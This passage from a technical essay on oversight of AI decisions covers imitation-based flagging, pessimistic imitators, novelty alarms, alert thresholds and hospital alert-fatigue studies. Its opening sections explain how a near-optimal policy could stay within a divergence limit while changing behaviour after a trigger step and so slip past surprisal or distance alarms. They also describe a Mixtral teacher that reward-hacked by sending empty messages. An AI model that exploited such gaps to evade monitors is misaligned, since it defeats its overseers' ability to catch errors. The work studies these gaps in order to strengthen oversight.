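5. When E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and all of them predict the goal-maximizing actions. The near-optimal policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore less than Δ bits.

In symbols, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something and d is a small constant:

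KL(near-optimal policy‖imitator) < K(E) + K(goal) + K(stopping number) + d

The bound has no term for how safe the human was or how much data the imitator learned from. A near-optimal policy for a flawed goal can be exactly what the developer wanted to prevent, as when the car stopped on the ramp.

More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and it does so very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular time step can be such an event, since step one billion happens only once and takes very little code to describe. An AI could imitate the human until that step and use its entire allowance of divergence afterward.

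The theorem also has a consequence for flags, though the paper does not state it. The policy in the proof chooses one definite action at each step, so the surprisal of its whole run is also below Δ bits. With a surprisal threshold above Δ, the system would never flag a decision, and with a lower threshold it would flag only a few. If Δ were 100 bits and the system flagged every decision with a surprisal above 10 bits, the reviewer would get at most nine flags, however long the AI continued.

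How serious this is in practice depends on Δ, which nobody has measured for a real system. If Δ is thousands of bits, the change in behavior might well trigger an ordinary threshold. The theorem also shows only that such a policy exists, not that training would produce it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. The AI played a teacher talking to a student. One unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and another served as the imitator. The teacher's reward for each reply depended on a separate program's rating of how positive the student's words were. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the imitator to 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits) per conversation.

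The teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which the program scored as neutral, giving a steady reward of 0.5. Starting this pattern used up much of the teacher's allowance in the first few messages, but continuing it used almost none. With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty exchanges. With 10 nats, it stayed silent only part of the time.

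GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model against 10-nat teacher | Unmodified, 84.7% | Unmodified, 71.0% |
| Unmodified model against 20-nat teacher | Unmodified, 88.7% | Unmodified, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the teacher was much further from real human behavior than from the model of it.

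They also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total divergence allowed, which halved the amount available per token. The 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. A flagging system that averages surprisal over a long run could therefore miss a lasting change in behavior that was unusual only at the start. It should also keep the highest scores and the running total.

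The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem relies on behavior being simple because it earns a high reward. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but the reward was not what made it simple. Mixtral also differs from the idealized imitator in the proof, and the teacher's silence was rude but not dangerous. No one tested whether a reviewer who received flags would have noticed the change, though it would be easy to notice that a teacher had stopped talking.

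### An imitator that assumes the worst

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator doesn't average over the possible models of the expert. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and asks the expert what to do with whatever probability is left over:

P_min(a|s) = lowest P_i(a|s) among the plausible models i

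probability of asking = 1 − Σ P_min(a|s)

The imitator ranks the models by weight to decide which are plausible. It keeps any model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious. The idea of planning for the worst plausible model goes back to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which applied it to an agent that pursues rewards.

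If the correct model of the expert starts with weight w, the probability that it always stays among the plausible models is at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, P_min can't exceed the expert's true probability for any action. If the expert would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, and an AI with any finite cap on its divergence from the imitator can't do it either. A flagging system that used P_min would therefore never rate a departure as more likely for the expert than it is. A program that changes its behavior at step one billion couldn't raise that rating, because including it among the plausible models can only lower the minimum.

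The price is the number of requests. The 2021 paper proves that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite expected sum:

expected sum of cubes ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

Requests therefore become rarer, but they may never stop. The bound is useless as a forecast, as the paper's toy example shows. There, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator considers 531,441 possible models of the agent's choices. With α at 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. But in 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

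Real experts are harder to model than this. The guarantee requires the correct model to be on the list from the start, and setting α requires guessing its weight. The full method also requires far too much computation to be practical, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues called a practical version an open problem. They suggested that a handful of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but were reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

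*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a version that can run on existing models. The system picks one of k models at random to propose an output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R failed attempts, the system declines to answer. For example, if s is 1 and two models give an output probabilities of 0.2 and 0.001, the system accepts that output only about 1% of the times a model proposes it.

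The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are. But the method works only if the safe models assign similar probabilities to outputs, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models' probabilities may overlap very little. A system using them could decline most requests because the models word their answers differently. Merging wordings that lead to the same action, as when calculating surprisal, should reduce this problem.

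### Signs that the records have run out

Disagreement among several expert models can reveal something that one model's entropy can't. In the table, three models choose between treatments A and B for two patients:

| | Doctors are divided | The models are guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1's probability for A | 50% | 90% |
| Model 2's probability for A | 50% | 10% |
| Model 3's probability for A | 50% | 50% |
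| Average for A | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Probability left over | 0% | 80% |

The averages and entropies are identical, but only the second patient lies outside what the models have learned. The 2021 paper uses the leftover probability to trigger a request, but calculates it from every plausible model instead of the three used here.

Separately trained models can also share a mistake. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that neural networks trained to imitate experts became more certain as situations moved away from the demonstrations. Combining several networks did not fully prevent this. A flagging system that used such a model would fail in the opposite way to one that used the idealized imitator. If the predicted spread of doses falls from 0.04 to 0.004, a dose 0.02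 from the average goes from half a spread away to five spreads away, and the system flags it for departing from a prediction that no evidence supports.

Rudner and colleagues used expert models to guide the training of a simulated robot hand that had to open a door. They gave every expert model the same average predictions and changed only its estimates of uncertainty. The hand succeeded at most 20% of the time with estimates from neural networks and almost always with those from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. This evidence is indirect, but it shows that calibration on familiar cases isn't enough.

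A system can also directly measure how far a new situation is from those on record. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that looks up earlier situations in which a human mentor recommended the action it is now considering. If the nearest one is too far from the current situation, the agent asks the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that this can make the agent perform nearly as well as the mentor in the long run, even when some errors are irreversible, while the share of decisions on which it asks falls towards zero.

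That fall can be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on requests over T decisions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the limit for a million decisions would be about 32,000 requests when n is 1, 178,000 when n is 3 and 534,000 when n is 10. A patient's file has far more than ten numbers, so a hospital would need a compact description of what makes two patients similar.

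That description also has to reflect risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as alike. Cohen's theorem also implies that a distance alarm can miss an AI that changes its behavior on a particular date, because step one billion may look just like the step before it.

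Researchers have tested alarms of this kind mostly on robots that learn from demonstrations. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) trained one network on successful runs to copy the outputs of another network with random weights. The copy is poor on unfamiliar inputs, so its error measures how new a situation is. A second score measures how much the robot's possible actions vary. Across five tasks, an alarm that required both scores to be high caught 91% of failed runs but also went off in 35% of successful ones. An alarm that required only one high score caught every failure but went off in 95% of successful runs.

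Novelty alone produced so many false alarms because robots often cope with new situations. But requiring both signals would be a mistake in a flagging system. The second signal depends on the robot being uncertain, and an AI trained to pursue a reward may have high confidence in an action even in a situation no expert has faced.

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents another way to reduce false alarms. The system gives each camera image a novelty score by comparing it with stored expert demonstrations, then uses a vision-language model to filter out anomalies that don't threaten the task. The robot should stop for a spilled cup, but not for someone walking past in the background. Before filtering, the novelty score ranked an anomalous image above a normal one 70.5% of the time on a varied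 set of ten tasks, and 86.7% of the time on a soldering task. With the filter, the system caught 85.8% of the images that showed a failure and passed 74.8% of the others. It can still miss actions done in the wrong order, such as button presses.

Both teams set their thresholds using only successful runs, as does *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026). A hospital could do the same without examples of AI errors. It would take 1,000 ordinary patients kept out of training, measure how far each lies from the nearest record, and set the threshold so that only ten exceed it. About 1% of ordinary patients would then trigger an alarm, as long as the hospital's patient population doesn't change.

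### Two separate notices

A flagging system should use two notices, because each requires a different response from the reviewer. "Experts would do otherwise" means that the records cover the situation and the AI has departed from them. "No expert evidence here" means that the records don't cover the situation, whatever the AI chose. The system should check for relevant records first, because a surprisal calculated without them means little.

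Suppose a hospital has three expert models, and an AI recommends drug C for a patient with a common infection. The hospital sends the first notice when the excess surprisal is above 4 bits. It sends the second when either the leftover probability is above 30% or the patient is further from the records than 99% of ordinary patients.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
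| Drug A | 93% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Drug B | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Drug C | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The records contain 640 similar patients, and the lowest probabilities add up to 97%, leaving 3% over. Drug C has an average probability of 1.7%, a surprisal of 5.9 bits and an excess surprisal of 5.4 bits. The notice reads: "Experts would do otherwise. In 640 similar cases, doctors chose drug A 590 times and drug C 11 times." The reviewer now has a specific disagreement to settle and can ask why the AI didn't choose drug A.

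The next patient has the same infection but recently had a new gene therapy that appears nowhere in the records. The AI again recommends drug C.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 70% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Drug B | 10% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Drug C | 20% | 15% | 50% | 15% |

Drug C now has an average probability of 28% and an excess surprisal of only 0.2 bits, so a system with only one kind of flag would let it through. But 60% of the probability is left over, and the notice reads: "There is no expert evidence for this case. The records include no patient who has had this therapy." The notice shouldn't name a drug that experts would probably choose, because the models have no basis for predicting one.

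The reviewer can't settle this case by comparing the AI with past practice, and there may be no outcomes to learn from. The reviewer should ask a specialist in the new therapy and postpone any step that can't be undone. If no specialist is available, the reviewer could follow *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), which recommends inaction over risky action when evidence is insufficient, but leaving an infection untreated is also a risk. The specialist's decision should go into the records so that there is some precedent for the next such patient.

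## Deciding which departures to raise

A system that flagged every departure and every unfamiliar case would send its reviewer more flags than anyone could read carefully. The designer needs a rule for choosing which cases to flag, and a way to predict how many errors the rule will miss and how many sound decisions it will flag. Signal detection theory provides terms for this. Flagging an error is a *hit*, failing to flag one is a *miss*, and flagging a sound decision is a *false alarm*. The *hit rate* is the share of errors that are flagged, the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound decisions that are flagged, and the *base rate* is the share of all decisions that are errors.

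Suppose a rule flags 80% of errors and 10% of sound decisions. The AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and its developer later improves it until it makes only 2:

| | 20 errors in 1,000 | 2 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 16 | 1.6 |
| Sound decisions flagged | 98 | 99.8 |
| Flag precision | 14% | 1.6% |
| Flags per error found | 7 | 63 |

The AI now makes a tenth as many errors, but the reviewer still gets about 100 flags, and almost all of them are false alarms. In general, with h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate,

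precision = h × b / [h × b + f × (1 − b)]

A flag still multiplies the odds that a decision is an error by h/f, which is 8, but those odds now start at 1 to 499 instead of 1 to 49. To keep precision at 14%, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1% without lowering the hit rate.

When errors are this rare, flags can do net harm. If the reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the sound decisions flagged, they introduce two errors and can correct at most 1.6.

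### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold produces fewer and more precise flags but misses more errors. The table assumes that the scores of sound decisions and of errors follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the 80% and 10% above.

| Sound decisions flagged | Errors flagged | Flags per 1,000 decisions (20 errors) | Precision with 20 errors | Precision with 2 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
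| 10% | 80% | 114 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 2.3% | 55% | 33 | 33% | 4.6% |
| 0.6% | 35% | 13 | 54% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 5 | 74% | 22% |

Real scores will look worse than this because errors that experts share get the same scores as sound decisions. If half of the 20 errors are shared, the lowest threshold in the table flags only 10% of the shared ones. The overall hit rate then falls from 80% to 45%, and precision drops to about 8%.

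The right threshold depends on what a flag is worth. If p is the probability that the decision is an error, then

expected gain = p × c × L − (1 − p) × w × G − t

Here c is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error, and L is the loss this avoids. The chance that the reviewer overturns a sound decision is w, the resulting loss is G, and the reviewer's time costs t. Suppose that a review costs $10 and that the reviewer corrects half of the errors and never overturns a sound decision. If an error costs $1,000, a flag is worth raising when p, the chance that the departure is an error, is above 2%. If an error costs $100, p has to be above 20%.

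### Adding a second condition

A designer can also require a decision to meet a second condition, besides a high departure score, before it is flagged. Suppose three quarters of the high-scoring errors meet that condition, but only a tenth of the high-scoring sound decisions do. With 2 errors in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer would then get about 11 flags instead of 101, and precision would rise from 1.6% to 11%. With 20 errors, it would rise from 14% to 55%. In both cases, the reviewer would lose a quarter of the errors that the score alone would have caught.

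High **stakes** don't make a decision more likely to be wrong, so flagging only high-stakes decisions may not change precision. But they make each correct flag more valuable, which justifies a lower threshold for flagging an anticoagulant than a vitamin. Someone can assign the stakes by hand, or a simulator can estimate them. In *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (2018), Gervasio, Myers and colleagues were exploring this with an AI in a simple grid world by looking for points where a small change in the action led to a very different outcome.

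**Irreversibility** also makes a flag more valuable, though not necessarily more precise. The system can wait for more evidence before flagging a decision that could easily be undone after a later check, but the reviewer has only one chance to stop a decision that can't be undone.

When the value gap is small, asking the reviewer to consider the expert's choice risks little value. Prioritizing small gaps may also raise the precision of flags, but nobody seems to have measured this. A small gap should move a departure up the queue, but a large gap shouldn't remove one, because the gap is only the AI's estimate.

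Notices about a lack of expert evidence need a separate allowance. A distance alarm set to go off for 1% of ordinary patients adds about 10 notices per 1,000 decisions, on top of any notices about departures.

A designer can also require that a departure persist. The hospital system of Hauskrecht and colleagues divided each patient's record at 8:00 every morning and scored each order twice, once against the patient's state before the order and again against the state a day later. The alert score was the lower of the two:

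alert score = min(score before, score after)

An order that looked odd on Monday but normal by Tuesday, perhaps because new test results had arrived, raised no alert. This spares the doctor a false alarm when the person who placed the order had anticipated the problem. But it can delay a real alert by up to a day, which would be too late for a dangerous dose.

### Setting the threshold from a budget

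The threshold often depends on how much time the reviewer has. A reviewer who has two hours a day and needs four minutes for each flag can review 30 flags a day. If the AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, the designer can rank last month's decisions by score and set the threshold at the score that 3% of them exceeded.

With the bell curves above, those 30 flags would include about 11 of the 20 errors. If the AI improves to 2 errors a day, the hospital can lower the threshold slightly and still raise 30 flags, but they would include only about one error. The reviewer would then spend about ten times as long for each error found. The hospital might give the reviewer fewer flags, or use the time for a harder kind of check.

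With a fixed threshold, the number of flags varies from day to day. If flags arrive independently at an average of 30 a day, about one day in 20 will bring 40 or more. They will often arrive together, because a new virus or a software update can make many decisions unusual at once. The designer needs either spare review capacity or a rule for which flags can wait. Taking the 30 highest scores at the end of each day would keep the number constant, but this works only for decisions that can wait until then.

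Setting a budget also means accepting some missed errors. Thirty flags a day leave nine of the original 20 errors unflagged, and the reviewer never sees them. This makes the hit rate harder to calculate than precision, which requires only the flagged decisions. A hospital could therefore use five of its 30 daily reviews for unflagged decisions chosen at random. Over 250 working days, those 1,250 reviews would find about 12 errors if 1% of unflagged decisions were wrong. That small number would give a rough estimate of how much the flags miss, and some of the 12 may be errors that experts would also make.

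### Alert loads in hospitals

The best measurements of what happens when people get more alerts than they can use come from the medication systems in hospitals, which have dealt with too many alerts for decades. This evidence is indirect, because the systems check doctors' orders rather than an AI's decisions, and most apply written rules instead of a model of what experts do.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, studied an emergency department in Seoul where 374,133 medication orders produced 39,286 alerts in under a year. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 of the alerts against the patients' records and found 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The figure doesn't describe all the alerts, because the sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode and excluded drug interactions. Park's team attributes the many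 irrelevant alerts to the system's rules, which ignored much of the patient's individual condition.

Doctors responded sensibly to 92.4% of the 382 alerts, mostly by ignoring irrelevant ones. But they responded wrongly to 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. They also responded wrongly to eight irrelevant alerts, which the researchers classed as unintended harm from the system. That makes 13 successes and eight cases of possible harm, a poor result even before counting the time spent. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, so a different panel might have produced somewhat different counts.

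The alert load was far heavier at two hospitals in Riyadh. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4,446,730 alerts over two and a half years, of which doctors overrode 95.2%. Each inpatient order produced more than three alerts on average. Almost 80% of the alerts were about duplicate drugs, and a doctor could trigger several just by making up a 9 mg dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths.

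Two pharmacists examined 307 of the overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. But most of the inappropriate overrides were of important alerts. For drugs to which a patient had a recorded allergy, 14 of 37 overrides were inappropriate, and for newly recorded allergies 21 of 37 were. This fits *alert fatigue*, in which people who get many useless alerts start to dismiss the important ones too, though the study had no group with fewer alerts for comparison.

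The Riyadh system also prompted doctors to type a reason for overriding. Of the 13,461 entries, 68% were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". A developer who plans to use reviewers' stated reasons to improve a flagging system should expect some of them to be nonsense too.

Fatigue can take time to appear. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, followed 993 doctors at the same Seoul hospital for 18 months after it introduced a new records system. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the order and didn't interrupt anyone. Doctors overrode 61.9% of them overall, but the trend turned upward after a year, and the rate was on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. Other changes at the hospital may have contributed, but a trial that tests flags for only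 a few weeks could easily miss an effect like this.

Even the 61.9% was probably too low. Park's team later found that doctors at the hospital often deleted an order after an alert, then prescribed the same thing within 48 hours. When the team counted these cases as overrides, the rate in their sample was 92.9%, though the choice of drugs and a new set of rules also contributed to the difference. A flagging system that counts a reviewer's clicks could undercount overrides in the same way, so it should check what finally happened.

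### Alerts from outliers and from learned errors

Flagging only statistical outliers can produce far fewer alerts. *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events* (2019) reports a 16-month trial of MedAware in one hospital ward. MedAware, a commercial system that compares prescriptions with patterns in past records, raised alerts on only 0.4% of orders. Nagata and colleagues count 282 alerts on 78,017 prescriptions, or about four a week. The ward's staff judged 85% of the alerts valid and 80% useful, and 43% led to changes in later orders.

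That is much better than the 55% of alerts that Hauskrecht's physicians found useful, and the higher threshold may explain part of the difference. But the trial doesn't report how many errors MedAware missed. If 1% of the 78,017 prescriptions had contained an error worth an alert, the useful 80% of alerts would have caught fewer than a third of those errors. A ward that wants few alerts may accept that risk, but one that relies on MedAware as its only check probably shouldn't.

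*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware generated close to 100 times fewer alerts at Sheba Medical Center in Israel than the hospital's older rules. It also cites a study at two Boston hospitals in which the existing system would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Outlier detection and rules evidently flag different things, so a hospital that replaced one with the other would gain some useful alerts and lose others.

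Acceptance is an unreliable measure of success. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested another system, MedGuard, which uses machine learning to find mismatches between drugs and diagnoses. It raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. But doctors could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the file and leaving the drug unchanged, which improves the records but doesn't necessarily prevent any harm.

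*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to miss nothing, the opposite of MedAware's approach. It covers only anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. The system combines 44 rules about the patient and 1,129 about drug interactions with a model trained on 75,200 past prescriptions, 812 of which had needed a pharmacist to intervene. It assigns a risk of 1 to any prescription that breaks a rule and otherwise uses the model's estimate of the probability that a pharmacist would intervene.

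This model learned from labelled errors, whereas an expert model learns what is usual. It can therefore catch common mistakes, provided that pharmacists recognised them. To do the same for an AI, a developer would first need a collection of the AI's known errors.

At least two pharmacists checked every anticoagulant prescription during the short test periods, so unlike the MedAware trial, this study could count misses. There were none:

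| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions checked | 466 | 966 | 417 |
| Errors | 12 (2.6%) | 82 (8.5%) | 22 (5.3%) |
| Alerts | 88 | 310 | 117 |
| False-alarm rate | 16.7% | 25.8% | 24.1% |
| Precision | 13.6% | 26.5% | 18.8% |

Hospital B had the highest precision because its base rate of errors was higher, even though the system raised false alarms on a larger share of sound prescriptions there than at any other hospital. With Hospital B's false-alarm rate and Hospital A's base rate, precision would have been about 9%. Precision at one hospital is therefore a poor predictor of precision at another, and precision measured on last year's version of an AI is a poor predictor for the current version.

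In a further test at Hospital C, four of seven alerts needed an intervention, but seven alerts are too few to support much of a conclusion. None of the 12 errors at Hospital A was missed, but with so few errors, the true hit rate could plausibly be as low as 74%.

An alert rate of 19 to 32% would be intolerable for a doctor in the middle of prescribing. Jeong's team instead sent the alerts to a dashboard for pharmacists, who were already reviewing the prescriptions and could decide which alerts to raise with the doctor. The team cites a study of another system, PharmaCheck, in which filtering by pharmacists raised the precision of the alerts from 20.1% to 71%. An organisation overseeing an AI could copy this arrangement by having a trained reviewer screen a long list of flags and pass the serious ones to a specialist. It would need staff for this, and the reviewer could dismiss flags that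 point to real errors.

| System | Alerts per 100 orders | What people made of the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules in Seoul (Park and colleagues) | 10.5 | 7.3% relevant, in a selected sample |
| Written rules in Riyadh (Alsaidan and colleagues) | 87 | Doctors overrode 95.2% |
| Outliers (MedAware) | 0.4 | 80% useful |
| Machine learning (MedGuard) | 2.3 | Doctors accepted 57% |
| Rules and machine learning (Jeong and colleagues) | 19 to 32 | 14 to 57% needed an intervention |

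The last column mixes several measures, so readers can't use it to rank the systems. The alert rates are easier to compare, and they differ by a factor of more than 200. Much of that difference comes from the designers' choices about how many missed errors to accept and who will read the alerts.

### What this reviewer expects

Another way to choose is to raise the decisions that would surprise the person watching. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that users who generally trust a system, such as a household robot, ask for an explanation mostly because it did something they didn't expect. *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators* describes operators who lose trust in a robot after a surprise and start controlling its every move, which defeats the purpose of having an autonomous robot.

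When Gervasio and colleagues saw one of their software agents suddenly change course, they would assume a fault, then inspect it and find that the change was justified. They proposed that an agent should predict when its actions will surprise people and explain itself before it acts. For example, a firefighting drone would announce that it was diverting to a fire that was growing faster than expected, and the supervisor could then send a different drone.

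Predicting surprise would seem to require a detailed model of the supervisor's mind. Gervasio's team avoided this by listing seven situations in which almost anyone would be surprised. Several are easy to detect:

- The agent does something different from what it did in similar situations before.
- It acts on information that the person doesn't have.
- It breaks a stated preference, such as entering a no-fly zone to avoid dangerous winds.
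- It abandons its current plan or target.
- It picks the less obvious of two options that work equally well.

The remaining two are an unusual situation and a route that seems to lead nowhere. Comparing an agent with its own past is particularly useful for oversight, because it needs no expert records and could reveal that a software update has changed the agent's behavior. However, there is very little evidence that such notices help. A simulation of drone firefighting had only four participants, though all of them found the advance explanations useful.

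Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, turned the idea into a simple procedure for a kitchen robot. For each action, the robot keeps a set of the actions that the user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the robot explains that action and adds it to the set. For example, when a user asks it to load some cups into the dishwasher, the robot drives to the dishwasher instead of the table. It explains that the dishwasher door is closed and that it can't open the door while holding cups. The next time, it drives there without comment. Each user can have separate sets, and a designer can fill them in advance with obvious pairs, such as opening a door and going through it.

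Their survey supports the basic assumption. Thirty-three people from universities read descriptions of odd robot behavior, rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. If half the people at one surprise rating wanted an explanation, about 77% would want one at the next rating up. The participants only imagined the robot, though, and the researchers didn't test the finished procedure on users.

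The procedure is poorly suited to catching errors because once the robot has explained an action, it treats that action as expected, whether or not it was right. An AI that gave the same wrong drug every day would raise a flag only on the first day. A flagging system could fix this by treating an action as expected only after the reviewer has approved it. It should also record the circumstances, because a second dose that is normal for one patient may be dangerous for another.

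A decision that would surprise an expert needs a flag even if it wouldn't surprise the reviewer, because the reviewer may share the AI's mistake. If it would surprise only the reviewer, a short explanation is probably enough. The AI should therefore use a model of the expert to choose which decisions to flag as possible errors, and it can use a model of the reviewer to choose how much to explain.

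### Before the act, after it, or in a batch

Raising a flag before the AI acts can prevent harm, but it also delays sound decisions. If each flagged decision waits half an hour for the reviewer, the rule at the start of this section would delay 98 sound decisions by a total of 49 hours to stop 16 errors. After the AI improves, the rule would cause about the same delay to stop one or two errors. Waiting is easier to justify when the act is irreversible and the delay does little damage, as with making a large bank transfer or deleting a database.

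For reversible decisions, the AI can usually go ahead while the flag is in the queue. An hourly dashboard like the one in Jeong's study may be enough if the reviewer can still change the prescription before the next dose. A system should therefore sort its queue by the last moment a correction would work, as well as by score.

Some decisions only become wrong later. In the MedAware trial, 60% of the alerts came after the hospital had already dispensed the drug, because a change in the patient's condition had made the prescription unsuitable. A check at the time of prescribing would have found nothing wrong. A flagging system should therefore rescore a decision whenever important new information arrives while the decision is still in effect.

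Other departures show up only in a batch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers look at results over days or weeks and may retrain the AI. The simulated diabetes policy that gave slightly too little insulin each time belongs to systemic oversight, since no single dose would justify an interruption. Batching also removes repetition. If an AI has prescribed the same unusual drug to 40 similar patients, one notice listing all 40 is easier to judge than 40 notices. Grouping alerts this way might have spared the doctors in Riyadh many duplicates. If the drug could do serious harm, the first few cases should still go out separately so that the reviewer learns of the problem before the fortieth patient.

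| The decision | When to flag it |
|---|---|
| Irreversible, and a delay does little harm | Before the act, which waits for the reviewer |
| Reversible, with serious consequences if left alone | Right after the act, with a deadline for correcting it |
| Minor, or part of a repeated pattern | In a daily or weekly batch |
| Already made, but the situation has changed | As soon as the new information makes it a departure |

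The hardest decisions are both irreversible and urgent, such as whether to give a clot-dissolving drug to a patient with a suspected stroke. The reviewer may have only minutes, and a delay can't be undone either. A hospital has to decide in advance who will answer such a flag, how quickly, and what the AI should do if nobody answers in time.

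## Explaining the departure against the expert's likely choice

When a flag shows that experts would probably have chosen something else, the reviewer needs to know why the AI preferred its own choice. In the hospital example, doctors gave drug A to 590 of 640 similar patients, but the AI recommended drug C. The AI could report that drug C works against the infection and that the patient isn't allergic to it, but if both points are also true of drug A, they don't explain why the AI preferred C.

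That question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", and an answer to it is a *contrastive explanation*. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P, the thing that happened, the *fact*, and Q, the alternative, the *foil*. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) takes these terms from Lipton's 1990 work. It also draws on a 2019 review of social science research by the computer scientist Tim Miller, which found that people mostly ask for and give contrastive explanations. The foil is usually whatever the person expected. A contrastive answer can be short because it leaves out everything that P and Q have in common.

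When people ask why an AI did something, they often don't state the foil, which is the alternative they expected. *Finding Uncommon Ground* gives the example of a household robot that puts a birthday cake on the patio table. If the owner asks why, "because it has to stay cool" is true but useless, since the owner already knows that. The owner expected the robot to use the fridge, so the useful answer is that the cake doesn't fit in it. The robot has to guess this foil, but a flagging system already has one, which is the expert model's most likely choice.

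A *counterfactual explanation*, often confused with a contrastive one, describes how the case would have to change for the AI to choose differently. A contrastive explanation compares two choices in the same case. Suppose the patient takes warfarin, and drug A dangerously strengthens its effect. "Drug A interacts with the patient's warfarin and drug C doesn't" is contrastive. "Without the warfarin, the AI would have recommended drug A" is counterfactual. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, describe the difference as one between an alternative outcome (contrastive) and an alternative cause (counterfactual). The distinction is less clear when there are only two options. A reviewer can use both kinds, and the counterfactual one identifies a fact worth checking.

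### From a difference in scores to an explanation

Buçinca and colleagues built their explanations for a task that lay people could do. Each question described a fictional person, and participants picked the best of seven exercises for that person. The system has four modules:

1. The *task model* chooses the fact, which is the AI's recommendation. The team fitted a scoring formula to 322 comparisons of exercises made by a kinesiologist, an expert on human movement, and used it to simulate an AI.
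2. The *human model* predicts the foil. It uses the same kind of formula, fitted to 100 choices by 20 lay people.
3. The *contrast module* finds the features on which the two exercises differ.
4. The *presentation module*, which uses the language model GPT-4, turns those features into a short text.

The contrast module works by subtraction:

Δ = w ∘ g(x, fact) − w ∘ g(x, foil)

Here x is the person, g lists how well an exercise suits that person on each feature, and w lists how much each feature matters. The symbol ∘ multiplies each entry of g by the corresponding entry of w. A positive entry in Δ favours the fact, a negative one favours the foil, and the explanation leaves out any feature whose entry is zero.

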